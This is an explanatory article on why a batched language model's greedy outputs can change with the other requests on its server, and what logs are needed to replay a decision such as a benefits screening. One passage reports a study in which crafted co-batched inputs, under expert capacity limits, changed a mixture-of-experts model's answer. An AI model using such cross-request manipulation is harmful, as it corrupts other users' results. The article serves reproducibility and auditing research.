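# Why a Language Model's Decision Can Depend on Its Batch, and What a Log Must Record to Replay It

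## How a model served in batches makes a decision

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies and public bodies now use these models to sort, grade and decide as well as to write. The model usually runs on a shared server that processes requests from many people together, in groups called batches. Batching saves time and money, but the same model, given the same prompt and with no random element, sometimes gives a different result because the other requests in its batch were different. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, point out that testing pipelines and live services are commonly built on the assumption that fixing the prompt and settings also fixes the computation.

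In this invented example, a benefits office uses a language model to screen applications. For each application, the office's software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, the eligibility rules and the applicant's file. The model replies with a few sentences of reasons, followed by one word, APPROVE or REFER. APPROVE starts the payments, and REFER puts the file in a caseworker's queue. The prompt is 1,200 tokens long and the reply is 150, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To keep the example simple, the model does no web searches or live database lookups.

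### From prompt to decision

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, each of which has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary, typically with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model then computes a score, called a logit, for every entry as a candidate for the next token.

*The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial by Hydari and Iqbal (2026), works through a toy example of a customer-support model with four possible next tokens. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. Each candidate token has a learned list of numbers, *w*, and a learned number, *b*, and its logit is *w* · *h* + *b*. With *h* = (1.0, 0.5), the token for "look up the order" has *w* = (2.0, 1.0) and *b* = 0, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other logits are 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking for clarification and −1.0 for denying the request.

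The software turns logits into probabilities by dividing each one by a setting called the temperature, raising *e* to the result, and scaling the four numbers so that they add up to one. At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Halving the temperature raises the most likely token's probability to 87%, while doubling it lowers that probability to 45%.

The decoding rule then determines which token is chosen. A sampling decoder draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "escalate" would come up about one time in five. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Most software treats a temperature of zero as a request for greedy decoding, because the formula divides by the temperature. The benefits office uses greedy decoding so that claims aren't decided by a random draw.

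The chosen token is appended to the text, the model computes new logits for the next position, and the loop repeats until the reply ends. Ordinary code then checks the last line of the reply for APPROVE or REFER and triggers the matching action. Hydari and Iqbal rightly insist on keeping these levels separate, because two replies can differ in every sentence of their reasons and still end in the same decision. But each token is also part of the input for every later token, so one changed word early in the reasons can change the last line.

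### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

One run through all the model's layers is a forward pass. A request needs many of them, in two phases.

The first phase, prefill, processes all 1,200 prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. The second phase, decode, produces the remaining tokens one at a time, with one pass through the model for each. If the prompt isn't split across passes, a 150-token reply therefore takes one prefill pass and 149 decode passes.

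Each new token depends on everything before it through a computation called attention, which compares the current position with all earlier positions and mixes in information from them. In every layer, attention uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. The server stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache is large; in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated that it takes 800 kilobytes per token for OPT, an older model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, the cache for the benefit application would reach about 1.1 gigabytes by the end of the reply.

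The server computes each token's keys and values once, in whatever batch the request is in at that moment, and caches them for use in every later step. The last word of the reply therefore depends on arithmetic from all the passes before it.

### Why servers combine requests

Decoding one request at a time leaves most of a processor's computing capacity unused. To produce each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) from memory, but it does very little computation with them. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on a 7-billion-parameter model, the main matrix operations took nearly as long for one decode token as for 128 prompt tokens. If forty requests are processed together, the chip fetches the weights once for all forty.

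*An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) models the time for a pass over *X* active requests as α + δ*X*, where α is the fixed time any pass needs for work such as loading the weights, and δ is the time an average request adds. Each request's share of that time is α/*X* + δ, which falls as the batch grows.

Batching saves so much money that operators are unlikely to give it up lightly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, a common data-centre chip. The model produced about 140 output tokens a second when it handled one request at a time, and 17,686 when the serving software managed the batch. At $4 an hour for the chip, the cost of a million output tokens fell from $7.96 to about 6 cents. A live service should expect smaller savings, because all the requests in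 this test were waiting at the start and the cost leaves out idle time, storage and networking.

Early servers ran each batch until its slowest request had finished, and only then accepted new requests. Orca, a serving system from 2022, let finished requests leave and waiting ones join between passes. Engineers now call this continuous batching, and it is the norm in serving software such as vLLM, the open-source engine that Kwon and colleagues introduced. A single pass can mix prompt tokens from a new request with one decode token each from requests whose replies are partly generated. Some servers also split a long prompt into chunks and spread its prefill over several passes, so that it does not hold up other requests.

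The benefit application arrives at such a server while, say, thirty other replies are in progress. Two of those finish, and another user's long contract comes in. A few passes later, traffic drops and only twelve requests remain. By the time the model produces APPROVE or REFER, the application has been through about 150 passes, and the other requests in its batch may have changed at any of them. *LLM-Emu* (2026) notes that arrivals, completions and growing sequences alter the shape of the batch at every step.

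Chu and colleagues observe that a user usually controls neither which requests share the batch nor when its shape changes. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, Horace He explains that the server's computation can be entirely repeatable, so that submitting exactly the same set of requests produces the same outputs. But one user supplies only one of those requests, and the rest depend on how busy the server is, so the user sees answers vary for no visible reason.

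### Two meanings of "batch"

So far "batch" has meant the serving batch, the requests that a server processes together in one pass. People also use the word for a batched prompt, which puts several cases into a single prompt. For example, the office could put 25 applications into one prompt and ask for 25 verdicts, so that it includes the instructions and rules once instead of 25 times. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, note that vendors recommend this practice for content moderation that doesn't have to happen in real time.

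A serving batch and a batched prompt can affect an answer in different ways. In a serving batch, the requests stay separate. Attention runs only over the tokens of one's own request, so the stranger's contract cannot inform the verdict on the benefit claim. The other requests can, however, change the sizes of the arrays the processor works with, and therefore how its sums are rounded. In a batched prompt, the other applications are part of the text, so when the model produces the twelfth verdict, its input includes the other 24 applications and the eleven verdicts it has already given. A strong application just before a middling one may affect the result, much as it might with a tired human examiner.

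The server handles a batched prompt as a single request and puts it in serving batches like any other, so both kinds of batching can affect a decision at once. Xie and Alanwar therefore treat the server's numerical noise as a separate factor and measure it with baseline runs.

Batch shape is the set of sizes in the computation: the number of requests, the number of tokens and the length of each sequence. Batch composition is which requests or items are in the batch, including their content. Replacing another user's 300-token question about tax with a 300-token question about cooking changes the composition but not the shape. A log can record just the sizes if a request's result depends only on shape, but it may have to store other people's text, which is more sensitive, if the result depends on composition. The result for a batched prompt clearly depends on composition, as well as on the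 order of the items and the slot each one occupies. Whether composition matters in a serving batch depends on how the kernels, the low-level programs on the chip, do their arithmetic.

### Why two runs can differ

Suppose an office runs an application through the model in January and gets REFER, then runs the same file again in March and gets APPROVE. Four things could have caused the change.

| Source of variation | What differs between the runs | Does a fixed seed control it? |
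|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The random draws that pick tokens | Yes, if the probabilities are also identical |
| Model or software version | The weights, or the programs that apply them | No |
| Serving batch | The requests that share each pass | No |
| Other items in the prompt | The text that the model receives | No |

A seed is the starting number for a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but repeats exactly from the same start. Fixing the seed fixes only the random draws. Greedy decoding makes no draws, so the seed has no effect, and in a log entry of "temperature 0, seed 0" only the temperature is useful. The experiments in *Exact on Paper* (2026) used those settings, and some graded answers still flipped when the same requests went to the server in a different order. Some commercial services let users set a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that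 these services may promise only a best effort to reproduce results, because the systems behind them can change.

Software changes can be easy to miss because the model keeps its name and weights. Verma changed only the attention backend, the set of kernels that computes attention, and kept the model, prompts and greedy decoding the same. Across three model families, the switch changed the text of between 39% and 55% of replies to school mathematics problems. When Verma repeated runs of one of the models on an unchanged backend, less than 1% of replies differed.

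In real deployments, a replayed decision can also differ for reasons outside the model, such as a case file that someone has updated since January or a new rule in the parser. An office can deal with these by saving the exact prompt and the version of its own code.

### Reproducing, explaining and justifying

An applicant whose claim got the result REFER might want to know whether the system produced that result, why it did, and whether it should have. Rerunning the decision shows only whether the system produced it.

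An explanation would identify the facts in the file that led to REFER. The model generated the reasons in its reply token by token, like the rest of the reply, so they may not be an explanation even though they look like one. Getting the same reasons a second time is no evidence that they describe what led to the verdict.

A repeatable decision can still be wrong. If the model misread the applicant's income, a perfectly repeatable system will misread it every time. Answers can also change while overall quality stays nearly the same. Verma tested this with prefix caching, in which a server keeps the key-value cache for a common opening, such as the office's standard instructions, and reuses it for later prompts. On 1,000 mathematics questions, turning the feature on changed the text of 47% of one model's replies, but average accuracy moved by only a tenth of a percentage point. About 1.5%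 of answers went from right to wrong and almost as many went from wrong to right, so the average hid errors that would still affect individual people.

Verma separates three standards for how closely a rerun must match the original: stable averages, stable results on a task within a stated tolerance, and identical tokens. Stable averages don't help a single applicant. A rerun that gives different reasons but ends in the same word has some value, but Verma asks for identical tokens in forensic audits.

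Running a past decision again can require knowing what else was in its batches, as well as the prompt, the settings, and the exact versions of the model and the software. The office has the prompt and the settings, and perhaps the versions, but it has no record of the 150 or so batches its request went through, because it never saw the other people's requests in them.

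## How other requests change the model's numbers

The other requests in those 150 batches can change the numbers the model computes for the benefit application because they affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. The chip rounds after almost every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total.

### Why the order of addition matters

Models store most of their numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and uses a separate exponent to place the decimal point. Thinking Machines illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits. Both 1230 and 23.4 fit in it, but their sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the computer rounds it to 1250.

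Suppose a computer has to add 1230, 4 and 4 in this format, and rounds each result to the nearest number that fits:

- (1230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding the other 4 gives 1234 again, which again rounds to 1230.
- 1230 + (4 + 4): the small numbers come to 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

Floating-point addition isn't associative, which means that (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*), even though the two are always equal in ordinary algebra. They can differ because chips round each sum to a limited number of binary digits, which depends on the number format. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

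In the customer-support example, the logit of 2.5 was the sum of two products, but a real model adds thousands of products to get one logit. Such a sum is a reduction, a step that combines many numbers into one, and the grouping and sequence of its additions is the reduction order. Two runs with the same inputs and weights can produce results that differ in the last digits if their reduction orders differ.

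### Why random timing isn't the main cause

A common explanation for varying answers is parallel computing. Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have many cores working at once. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on H100 GPUs, which have 114 cores each. Suppose that 100 cores each hold one number and add it to a shared total as soon as they are ready. The hardware operation they use, an atomic add, ensures that every number is counted, but the order depends on which core finishes first. Running the program twice could therefore give two different totals.

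Thinking Machines accepts that some kernels behave like this, but points out that a typical forward pass of a language model contains no atomic adds. A batch often has enough rows for each core to do a whole sum by itself. When programmers split a sum among several cores, they can have the cores produce, say, five subtotals of 20 numbers each, and then add the subtotals in a set order. This adds very little time. Gond and colleagues also report that the kernels in the forward pass don't use atomic reductions, and Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, call such operations uncommon in current models.

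Thinking Machines multiplied the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices of random numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result matched the reference bit for bit. The GPU was using floating-point numbers and many parallel threads, so if random timing were the cause, the results should have varied.

Changing the number of rows in a matrix multiplication can change the result for an individual row. In a language model, each row of the input matrix belongs to one token, so a bigger batch means more rows. Thinking Machines multiplied a 2,048-by-4,096 matrix by a second matrix, then multiplied the first row alone by that same second matrix. Mathematically, the first row's result doesn't depend on the other rows, but the two results differed by as much as 1669.25.

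The inputs behind the 1669.25 difference were evenly spaced from −1000 to 1000, so a single product could be as large as a million, and each result was the sum of 4,096 products. Adding these from first to last takes the running total to about a billion before the later products, which have the opposite sign, cancel nearly all of it. The difference is less than two parts in a million of that peak. Because the inputs are artificial, the figure isn't an estimate of how far a logit moves in a working model. The demonstration does prove that the number of rows affects the result, and anyone who repeats it on the same hardware and software should get the same difference each time.

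A kernel is run-to-run deterministic if it gives identical results whenever exactly the same batch goes through it again on the same hardware and software. It is batch-invariant if a row gets identical results whatever else is in the batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, define this formally. They write *F*ₙ for a kernel working on a batch *X* of *n* rows. The kernel is batch-invariant if

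*F*ₙ(*X*)ᵢ = *F*ₘ(*X*′)ⱼ whenever *x*ᵢ = *x*′ⱼ,

for all batch sizes *n* and *m* and all positions *i* and *j*. They also define a weaker property, position invariance. A kernel has it if, at a fixed batch shape, moving a row to another place in the batch leaves that row's result unchanged. In symbols, *F*ₙ(*PX*) = *PF*ₙ(*X*) for any reordering *P*. Most of the standard kernels that Zhao and colleagues list are position-invariant but not batch-invariant.

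Thinking Machines expects CPUs and TPUs, Google's AI chips, to have the same source of variation as GPUs.

### How batch shape selects the reduction order

Programmers let the order of addition vary because a fixed order would leave cores idle. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a chip with two cores. If the batch holds one row, the kernel splits it between the cores. One core computes *a* + *b*, the other computes *c* + *d*, and the kernel then adds the two subtotals. If the batch holds four rows, each core has enough work with whole rows, and it adds each row's numbers from left to right.

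Suppose the row is 1230, 4, 4 and 4, in the three-digit format from before. The exact sum is 1242. When the row runs alone, the subtotals are 1230 and 8, and the result is 1240. When it runs with three other rows, rounding removes each 4 in turn, and the result is 1230. The numbers in the other three rows don't affect this result.

The main reductions in a forward pass occur in three operations: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

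**RMSNorm** rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, to keep the values in a manageable range. It divides each number by the square root of the mean of the squares, then multiplies it by a learned weight. Computing that mean is a reduction over the whole list. When there are many tokens, the kernel assigns each token to a single core. Going from 200 tokens to 2,000 then gives each core more tokens to process in turn, but the order of addition within each sum stays the same. With very few tokens, some cores would be idle, so a fast kernel may split each token's list among several cores, which changes the order of addition.

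**Matrix multiplication** takes up much of the computing time. Each number in the output is a sum of *K* products, where *K* is the length of the input row. The kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and assigns them to cores. In an example from Thinking Machines, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a modern GPU busy. Split-K gives more cores work by cutting the *K* products into segments, summing the segments on different cores, and adding the subtotals. Gond and colleagues note that the shapes of the matrices determine whether a kernel uses split-K and how many segments it makes.

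The order of addition can also depend on which GPU instruction a kernel uses. GPUs have circuits called tensor cores that multiply whole tiles at once, and instructions for different tile sizes can add the products in different orders. An instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its computation on a batch of 32, so a fast kernel switches to a smaller one. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores at all.

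**Attention** adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens in a request. During prefill, the kernel has plenty of parallel work, but during decode it often has to split the key-value cache into segments to keep the chip busy, which is called split-KV. A cache of 1,000 tokens might become four segments of 250, with a subtotal for each. Kernels can often omit split-K with little loss of speed, but Thinking Machines warns that this isn't true of split-KV, because without it a single request with a very long cache can take a long time.

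Bao and colleagues found a clear example of a batch-dependent number of splits in a released attention kernel. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

```
base_blocks = batch_size * 8
avg_pages   = ceil(total_pages / batch_size)
num_splits  = 1
if avg_pages >= 4:
    target     = 528 if avg_pages >= 32 else 264
    num_splits = min(64, ceil(target / base_blocks))
```

A page is a fixed-size block of the key-value cache, and the target is roughly the number of pieces of work the kernel should create. Suppose the benefit application goes through this code while 31 requests are active and they average more than 32 pages each. Then base_blocks is 248, and 528 divided by 248 rounds up to 3 splits. When traffic drops to 12 requests, base_blocks falls to 96 and the number of splits rises to 6. If a page holds 16 tokens, the 1,200-token prompt fills 75 pages. The kernel sums them in three segments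 of 25 pages when 31 requests are active and in six segments of 12 or 13 pages when 12 are active, although nothing in the file has changed.

The number of splits also depends on the lengths of the other requests. If the other eleven were short enough to bring the average below 32 pages, the target would fall to 264 and the application would get three splits again.

This kernel came from a collection of 131 written by language-model agents. In 83 of them, an item's result should not have depended on the rest of the batch, but Bao and colleagues confirmed that it did in 19 (23%). At least half of the attention kernels were affected, the highest share of any type. These percentages can't be applied to commercial servers, which mostly run other kernels. But Thinking Machines describes similar behaviour in FlashInfer, a library of attention kernels, which picks the largest segment size that still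 keeps every core busy.

A model too big for one chip needs one more reduction. Several chips each compute part of a result, then add the parts together in a step called all-reduce. In the common ring version, the order of addition depends on where a token sits in the batch. This table combines the findings of Gond and colleagues with those of Zhao and colleagues, who build on Gond's work. It also includes the causes that Thinking Machines describes.

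| Operation | What it adds up | What can change the order | Same result in another position, at the same batch shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Squares of one token's numbers | Too few tokens to occupy the cores | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication | Products along one token's row | Split-K, or a different tensor-core instruction | Usually |
| Attention with split-KV | Contributions from earlier tokens | Number of requests and their lengths | Not guaranteed |
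| Ring all-reduce | Partial results from several chips | Position in the batch | Not guaranteed |

The entry for matrix multiplication is "usually" because of stream-K, a technique that balances the load by splitting different output tiles in different ways. A token's result can therefore depend on its position.

The chip sometimes processes more rows than there are active requests. Zhao and colleagues explain that serving software often prepares a decode pass in advance for a few fixed sizes and fills the spare places with dummy tokens. A pass with 31 requests might therefore run at size 32, and adding or removing one request may not change the shape.

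These operations recur in every layer. Llama-3.1-8B, which Gond and colleagues used in their tests, has 32 layers. A difference in the last digit of one layer's output carries into the next layer's sums and into the keys and values that the server caches for later tokens.

### Chunked prefill and prefix caching

The server can also split the same prompt in different ways. With chunked prefill, the chunk boundaries can depend on how busy the server is.

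Thinking Machines explains that attention is batch-invariant only if the reduction order for the 1,000th token is the same whether the cache holds none of the earlier tokens or all 999. A kernel that handles cached tokens separately from new ones does not meet this condition. If such a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, a 128-token sequence that arrives all at once makes four full blocks. If 80 of those tokens are in the cache, the kernel splits them into blocks of 32, 32 and 16, then splits the 48 new ones into blocks of 32 and 16. The same 128 tokens now give five subtotals instead of four, with different boundaries. In September 2025, Thinking Machines said that vLLM's Triton attention kernel worked this way.

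Prefix caching can create the same kind of boundary between the office's standard instructions and the rest of the prompt. The boundary disappears if the server has deleted the cached instructions to make room. A request that finished before the benefit application arrived can therefore affect how the server rounds numbers when it processes the application. This would help explain why prefix caching changed so many replies in Verma's test, although that test didn't isolate the effect of block boundaries.

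### Whether the other users' words matter

All the causes described so far are sizes, lengths, positions or boundaries, and Gond and colleagues argue that this is true in general. In their account, a token's result varies because the chip performs that token's own additions in a different order, and the values of the other tokens do not affect the result.

In a matrix multiplication, a token's output depends only on that token's row and the model's weights. RMSNorm uses only the token's own list, and attention reads only the request's own cache. Other requests can therefore affect the results only by changing the reduction order, and Gond and colleagues observe that most GPU kernels use the same order for every batch of the same shape. Replacing the question about tax with the one about cooking should therefore leave every bit of the benefit application's numbers unchanged.

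This argument is about dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Gond and colleagues tested their system on one, Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test. Their system processes each prompt separately during prefill and always pads the batch to the same size during decode. They ran 32 prompts on each of three large models, first one at a time and then all together. When a prompt ran alone, dummy tokens filled the other places in the decode batch, and when all the prompts ran together, tokens from the other prompts took 31 of those places. The output tokens were identical in every case, and so were the log probabilities of the chosen tokens. Comparing log probabilities is a much stricter check than comparing tokens alone, because it would usually reveal a change in the logits too small to alter the choice of token.

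The test was short, with at most eight output tokens per prompt. Zhao and colleagues had also turned off split-KV during decode and fixed the order of the all-reduce step, because a constant batch size doesn't guarantee a constant reduction order in either. The result is good evidence that the batch's contents don't matter once the reduction order is controlled, but it doesn't show that an ordinary server would pass the same test.

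The contents of other requests affect the model's numbers indirectly. A question that needs a long answer stays in the batch longer than one that needs a single word, so it changes the shape of later passes. Someone who has recorded those shapes can account for the effect without the question itself.

### How mixture-of-experts models route tokens

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of a standard model contains attention and a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with several smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral-8×7B, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. It has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token, according to *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov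 and Yona, 2024).

A small component called the router chooses the experts. *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026) gives the usual method. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers, *x*, by a matrix of learned weights to get a score for each expert, and turns the scores into probabilities. It keeps the *k* highest and combines the outputs of those experts:

*y* = *w*₁ · FFN₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ · FFNₖ(*x*),

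where FFN₁ to FFNₖ are the chosen experts and *w*₁ to *w*ₖ are their weights.

In this basic form, each token gets its own top *k* experts independently of the rest, and *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) confirms that this holds under continuous batching. The experts then process tokens from many users together. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 tokens activated 62% of the experts and a batch of 64 activated 95%.

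Tokens from other requests could affect a request's result either by taking up space that its tokens need in an expert or by changing the size of the computation that an expert performs.

### When an expert runs out of room

Routers don't spread tokens evenly, and a few popular experts can end up with most of the work. To keep the load manageable, some designs limit how many tokens an expert may process in one pass. Hayes and colleagues give the usual formula for this capacity:

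capacity = round(*k* × *C* × *B* × *T* / *n*),

where *k* is the number of experts per token, *B* the number of sequences in the batch, *T* the number of tokens in each, and *n* the number of experts. *C* is a safety factor. At *C* = 1, there is exactly enough room if the router spreads the tokens perfectly evenly.

For example, a model might have two experts and send each token to one of them. The batch contains two tokens from a stranger's request, followed by two from the benefit application. With *C* = 1, each expert has room for 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 tokens. The router scores expert 1 highest for both of the application's tokens.

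If the stranger's tokens go to expert 2, the application's tokens get both places in expert 1. If the stranger instead sends text of the same length whose tokens also score highest for expert 1, those tokens take both places, because the server assigns places in batch order. Some designs then send the application's tokens to expert 2. Others drop them, which means the tokens skip the experts in this layer and enter the next layer with their numbers unchanged.

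The batch has the same shape in both cases, and only the other user's text differs. Different weights act on the application's tokens, or none do, so the change no longer comes from rounding.

The example uses token-choice routing, in which the system finds the best experts for each token. Expert-choice routing instead finds the highest-scoring tokens for each expert. Suppose an expert has two places and one of the application's tokens scores 0.6 for it. That token gets a place if the other tokens score 0.5 and 0.4, but not if they score 0.9 and 0.8. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) points out that under expert-choice routing some tokens end up with several experts and others with none.

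Puigcerver and colleagues studied image models, but their conclusion about capacity limits also applies to text. When tokens from different inputs compete for the same places in an expert, the model still gives the same results for the same whole batch, but its result for a single input can depend on the other inputs in the batch. To repeat a decision, an office would need those other inputs, or at least a record of which experts its own tokens reached.

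Hayes and colleagues showed that this can change an answer. They gave Mixtral the sum "1+1=" in a batch with seven other inputs of equal length, and limited each expert to 38 of the batch's 96 tokens. The model's most likely next token was "2", with a probability of about 26%. When they changed only the contents of the other seven inputs, the most likely token became "1". The same method didn't produce an error when each expert could take at least half the batch's tokens, or when the sum came first in the batch, where its tokens were assigned places before the others.

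This experiment is a poor guide to ordinary traffic because Hayes and colleagues deliberately chose the other inputs to cause the error and had to add the capacity limit themselves. The method failed on Mixtral's standard version, which has no limit.

### Whether current servers still drop tokens

Judging by the published software, open-source serving systems no longer seem to drop tokens as normal practice. The modern alternative is a grouped matrix multiplication, a single kernel that handles a different number of rows for each expert. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes one that needs no fixed capacity, although that software is for training models, not serving them.

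NVIDIA's *core.inference.moe.vllm_fused_moe* documents a serving kernel that closely copies vLLM's. The kernel sorts the tokens by expert and adds dummy rows until each expert's share fills a whole number of tiles. It allocates enough memory for the largest case, and the documentation mentions no capacity limit.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes how to use a beta mode that makes outputs independent of the batch. It lists several mixture-of-experts models as tested in this mode, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is indirect evidence that the software doesn't drop tokens whenever an expert fills up, because those models shouldn't have passed if it did.

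None of this shows whether closed commercial services set a capacity limit. An operator could set one, and a customer would be unlikely to notice.

Loading many experts from memory slows decoding, so *XShare* proposes choosing experts for the batch as a whole instead of for each token separately. A token's experts would then depend on the other tokens in the batch, including those from other people's requests, even if every expert had unlimited room.

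### Tokens per expert and the shape of the computation

Even if no expert drops a token, the number of tokens each expert receives still depends on the text of the requests. *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* notes that an expert's matrix multiplication has one row for each token sent to it. The swap from tax to cooking might therefore increase an expert's rows from 5 to 20, though it would leave the matrices in a dense model the same size.

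Whether this affects the benefit application depends on how the kernel picks its settings. The kernel that NVIDIA documents picks tile sizes from the expected number of tokens in the whole pass, the number of experts, and the number of experts per token, not from the number of tokens each expert receives. If tiles are 16 rows high, an expert with 5 tokens gets one tile and an expert with 20 gets two, but the settings for adding up each row stay the same. With this design, other users' words change how much work each expert does but not the reduction order for the application's tokens.

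Speed is a good reason to change this design. *RaMP* (2026) compares two GPUs that each hold 16 experts and receive 128 tokens. On the first, every expert gets 8 tokens, which exactly fill a tile of 8 rows. On the second, four experts get 30 tokens each and eight get one each, so taller tiles are worthwhile because they save the chip from reading a busy expert's weights several times. In a recorded batch from a real model spread over eight GPUs, the fastest tile height ranged from 6 to 32 rows, while vLLM's tuning used 24 rows on all eight. Across seven models, a single setting was best for every GPU in at most 16% of batches of 128 tokens or more.

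If a server adjusted its settings to the routing, the words in other people's requests could influence which kernel runs. Different settings could change the number of products the kernel handles at a time or lead to a different tensor-core instruction, and either could change the last digits of the results. A taller tile doesn't necessarily change how the chip adds up each row.

There is little evidence that expert routing causes batch dependence in practice. Bao and colleagues list it as a possible source after inspecting the code of mixture-of-experts kernels, but their tests didn't confirm a single case. Two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3, were among the models that passed the test by Zhao and colleagues. Swapping dummy tokens for real prompts must have changed how many tokens at least some experts received, but the results still matched to the last bit. That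 suggests the counts didn't affect the results on the version of vLLM they used, at least over eight tokens. An auditor of a server with different kernels would need to run a similar test before assuming that a record of batch sizes is enough.

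## How a near-tie turns a rounding difference into a different answer

Most of these rounding differences don't change the text. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so a rounding difference matters only if the top two logits are nearly equal. The gap between them is called the margin. At a near-tie, the margin is so small that rounding can reverse the order of the top two tokens. The model then chooses a different token even though all the earlier tokens were the same, which is called a token flip.

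### The margin condition

Suppose a server computes the same step in two different batches, and no logit differs between them by more than *e*. In the first batch, token A leads token B by a margin *m*. The worst that can happen to A is that its own logit falls by *e* while B's rises by *e*, which leaves A ahead by *m* − 2*e*. The other tokens started no higher than B, so they can't get any closer. The top token therefore stays the same whenever

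*m* > 2*e*.

In the benefits example, the model has written its reasons and is about to produce the verdict, which we assume is a single token. APPROVE has a logit of 14.3125 and REFER has 14.25. The server stores logits in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so it has no value between these two logits.

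If APPROVE drops one grid step in a different batch and REFER rises one, REFER leads by 14.3125 to 14.25, and the file goes to a caseworker instead of payments starting. If only APPROVE drops, the two tie and the software applies its tie-breaking rule, for example picking the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. With *e* equal to one grid step, the condition requires a margin above 0.125, so APPROVE would need a lead of at least three steps to be safe.

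A margin below 2*e* doesn't always produce a flip. If both logits rise by one step, for example, their order stays the same. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the exact rule in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. Leaving aside exact ties, the top token changes only if some rival's logit rises relative to the top token's by more than the original gap between them. They compared two number formats, not batches, but the rule follows from simple algebra and holds for any source of difference.

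Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove a slightly tighter version of the 2*e* condition. They replace 2*e* with *s*, the largest change in any logit minus the smallest, counting decreases as negative. The top token can't change while the margin exceeds *s*, which is never more than 2*e*.

### How far a batch moves the logits

Wu and Xu also measured these changes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and recorded all 152,064 logits for the first token of each answer. They ran each prompt in bfloat16 on vLLM, first alone and then in a batch of 50. The largest logit change per prompt averaged 0.28, about as large as the change caused by switching from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 in a separate comparison. The top token changed on 5 of the 500 prompts, or 1.0%. When Wu and Xu repeated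 25 prompts without changing the set-up, every logit stayed the same.

With *e* at 0.28, the margin condition rules out a flip only when the margin is above 0.56. Sixty-two prompts had margins below 0.5, so the condition is much stricter than it needs to be. The largest of the 152,064 changes usually falls on a token with no chance of being chosen, while the changes to the two leading tokens are smaller.

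The flips occurred only at narrower margins. Wu and Xu compared several 16-bit set-ups, including both of these, with a 32-bit reference run. Every changed token was on one of the 39 prompts where the reference margin was below 0.25. If a prompt gets different tokens alone and in a batch, at least one of them must differ from the reference token, so the five flips caused by batching must be among those 39 prompts. The flip rate was therefore about one in eight for those prompts and zero for the other 461.

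Wu and Xu also prove limits on how far the probabilities can move, measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the tokens' probabilities. At temperature *T*, the total variation is at most tanh(*s*/4*T*), which is never more than *e*/2*T*. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, the limit is *s*²/8*T*². Both limits held in 7,000 comparisons, and the average shift was about 7% of the *e*/2*T* limit.

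The verdict in the benefits example is the worst case that the tanh formula allows. When APPROVE falls one grid step and REFER rises one, *s* is 0.125. If no other token has a noticeable probability, APPROVE goes from 51.56% to 48.44% at temperature 1, and this shift of 3.12 percentage points is enough to reverse the decision.

The experiment covered one model, one type of GPU and only the first token of each answer, and half the prompts had 40 tokens or fewer. An application with 1,200-token prompts could behave differently.

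### How often tokens flip

Chu and colleagues studied whole replies from five models. They compared each request in batches of several sizes with a reference run that doesn't depend on the batch. They counted only the steps up to the first difference, because after that the two runs are continuing different texts and a mismatch is no longer evidence about rounding. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of the counted steps flipped.

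| Model | Steps that flipped, across three test sets | Reference token among the batched run's top two | Among its top three |
|---|---|---|---|
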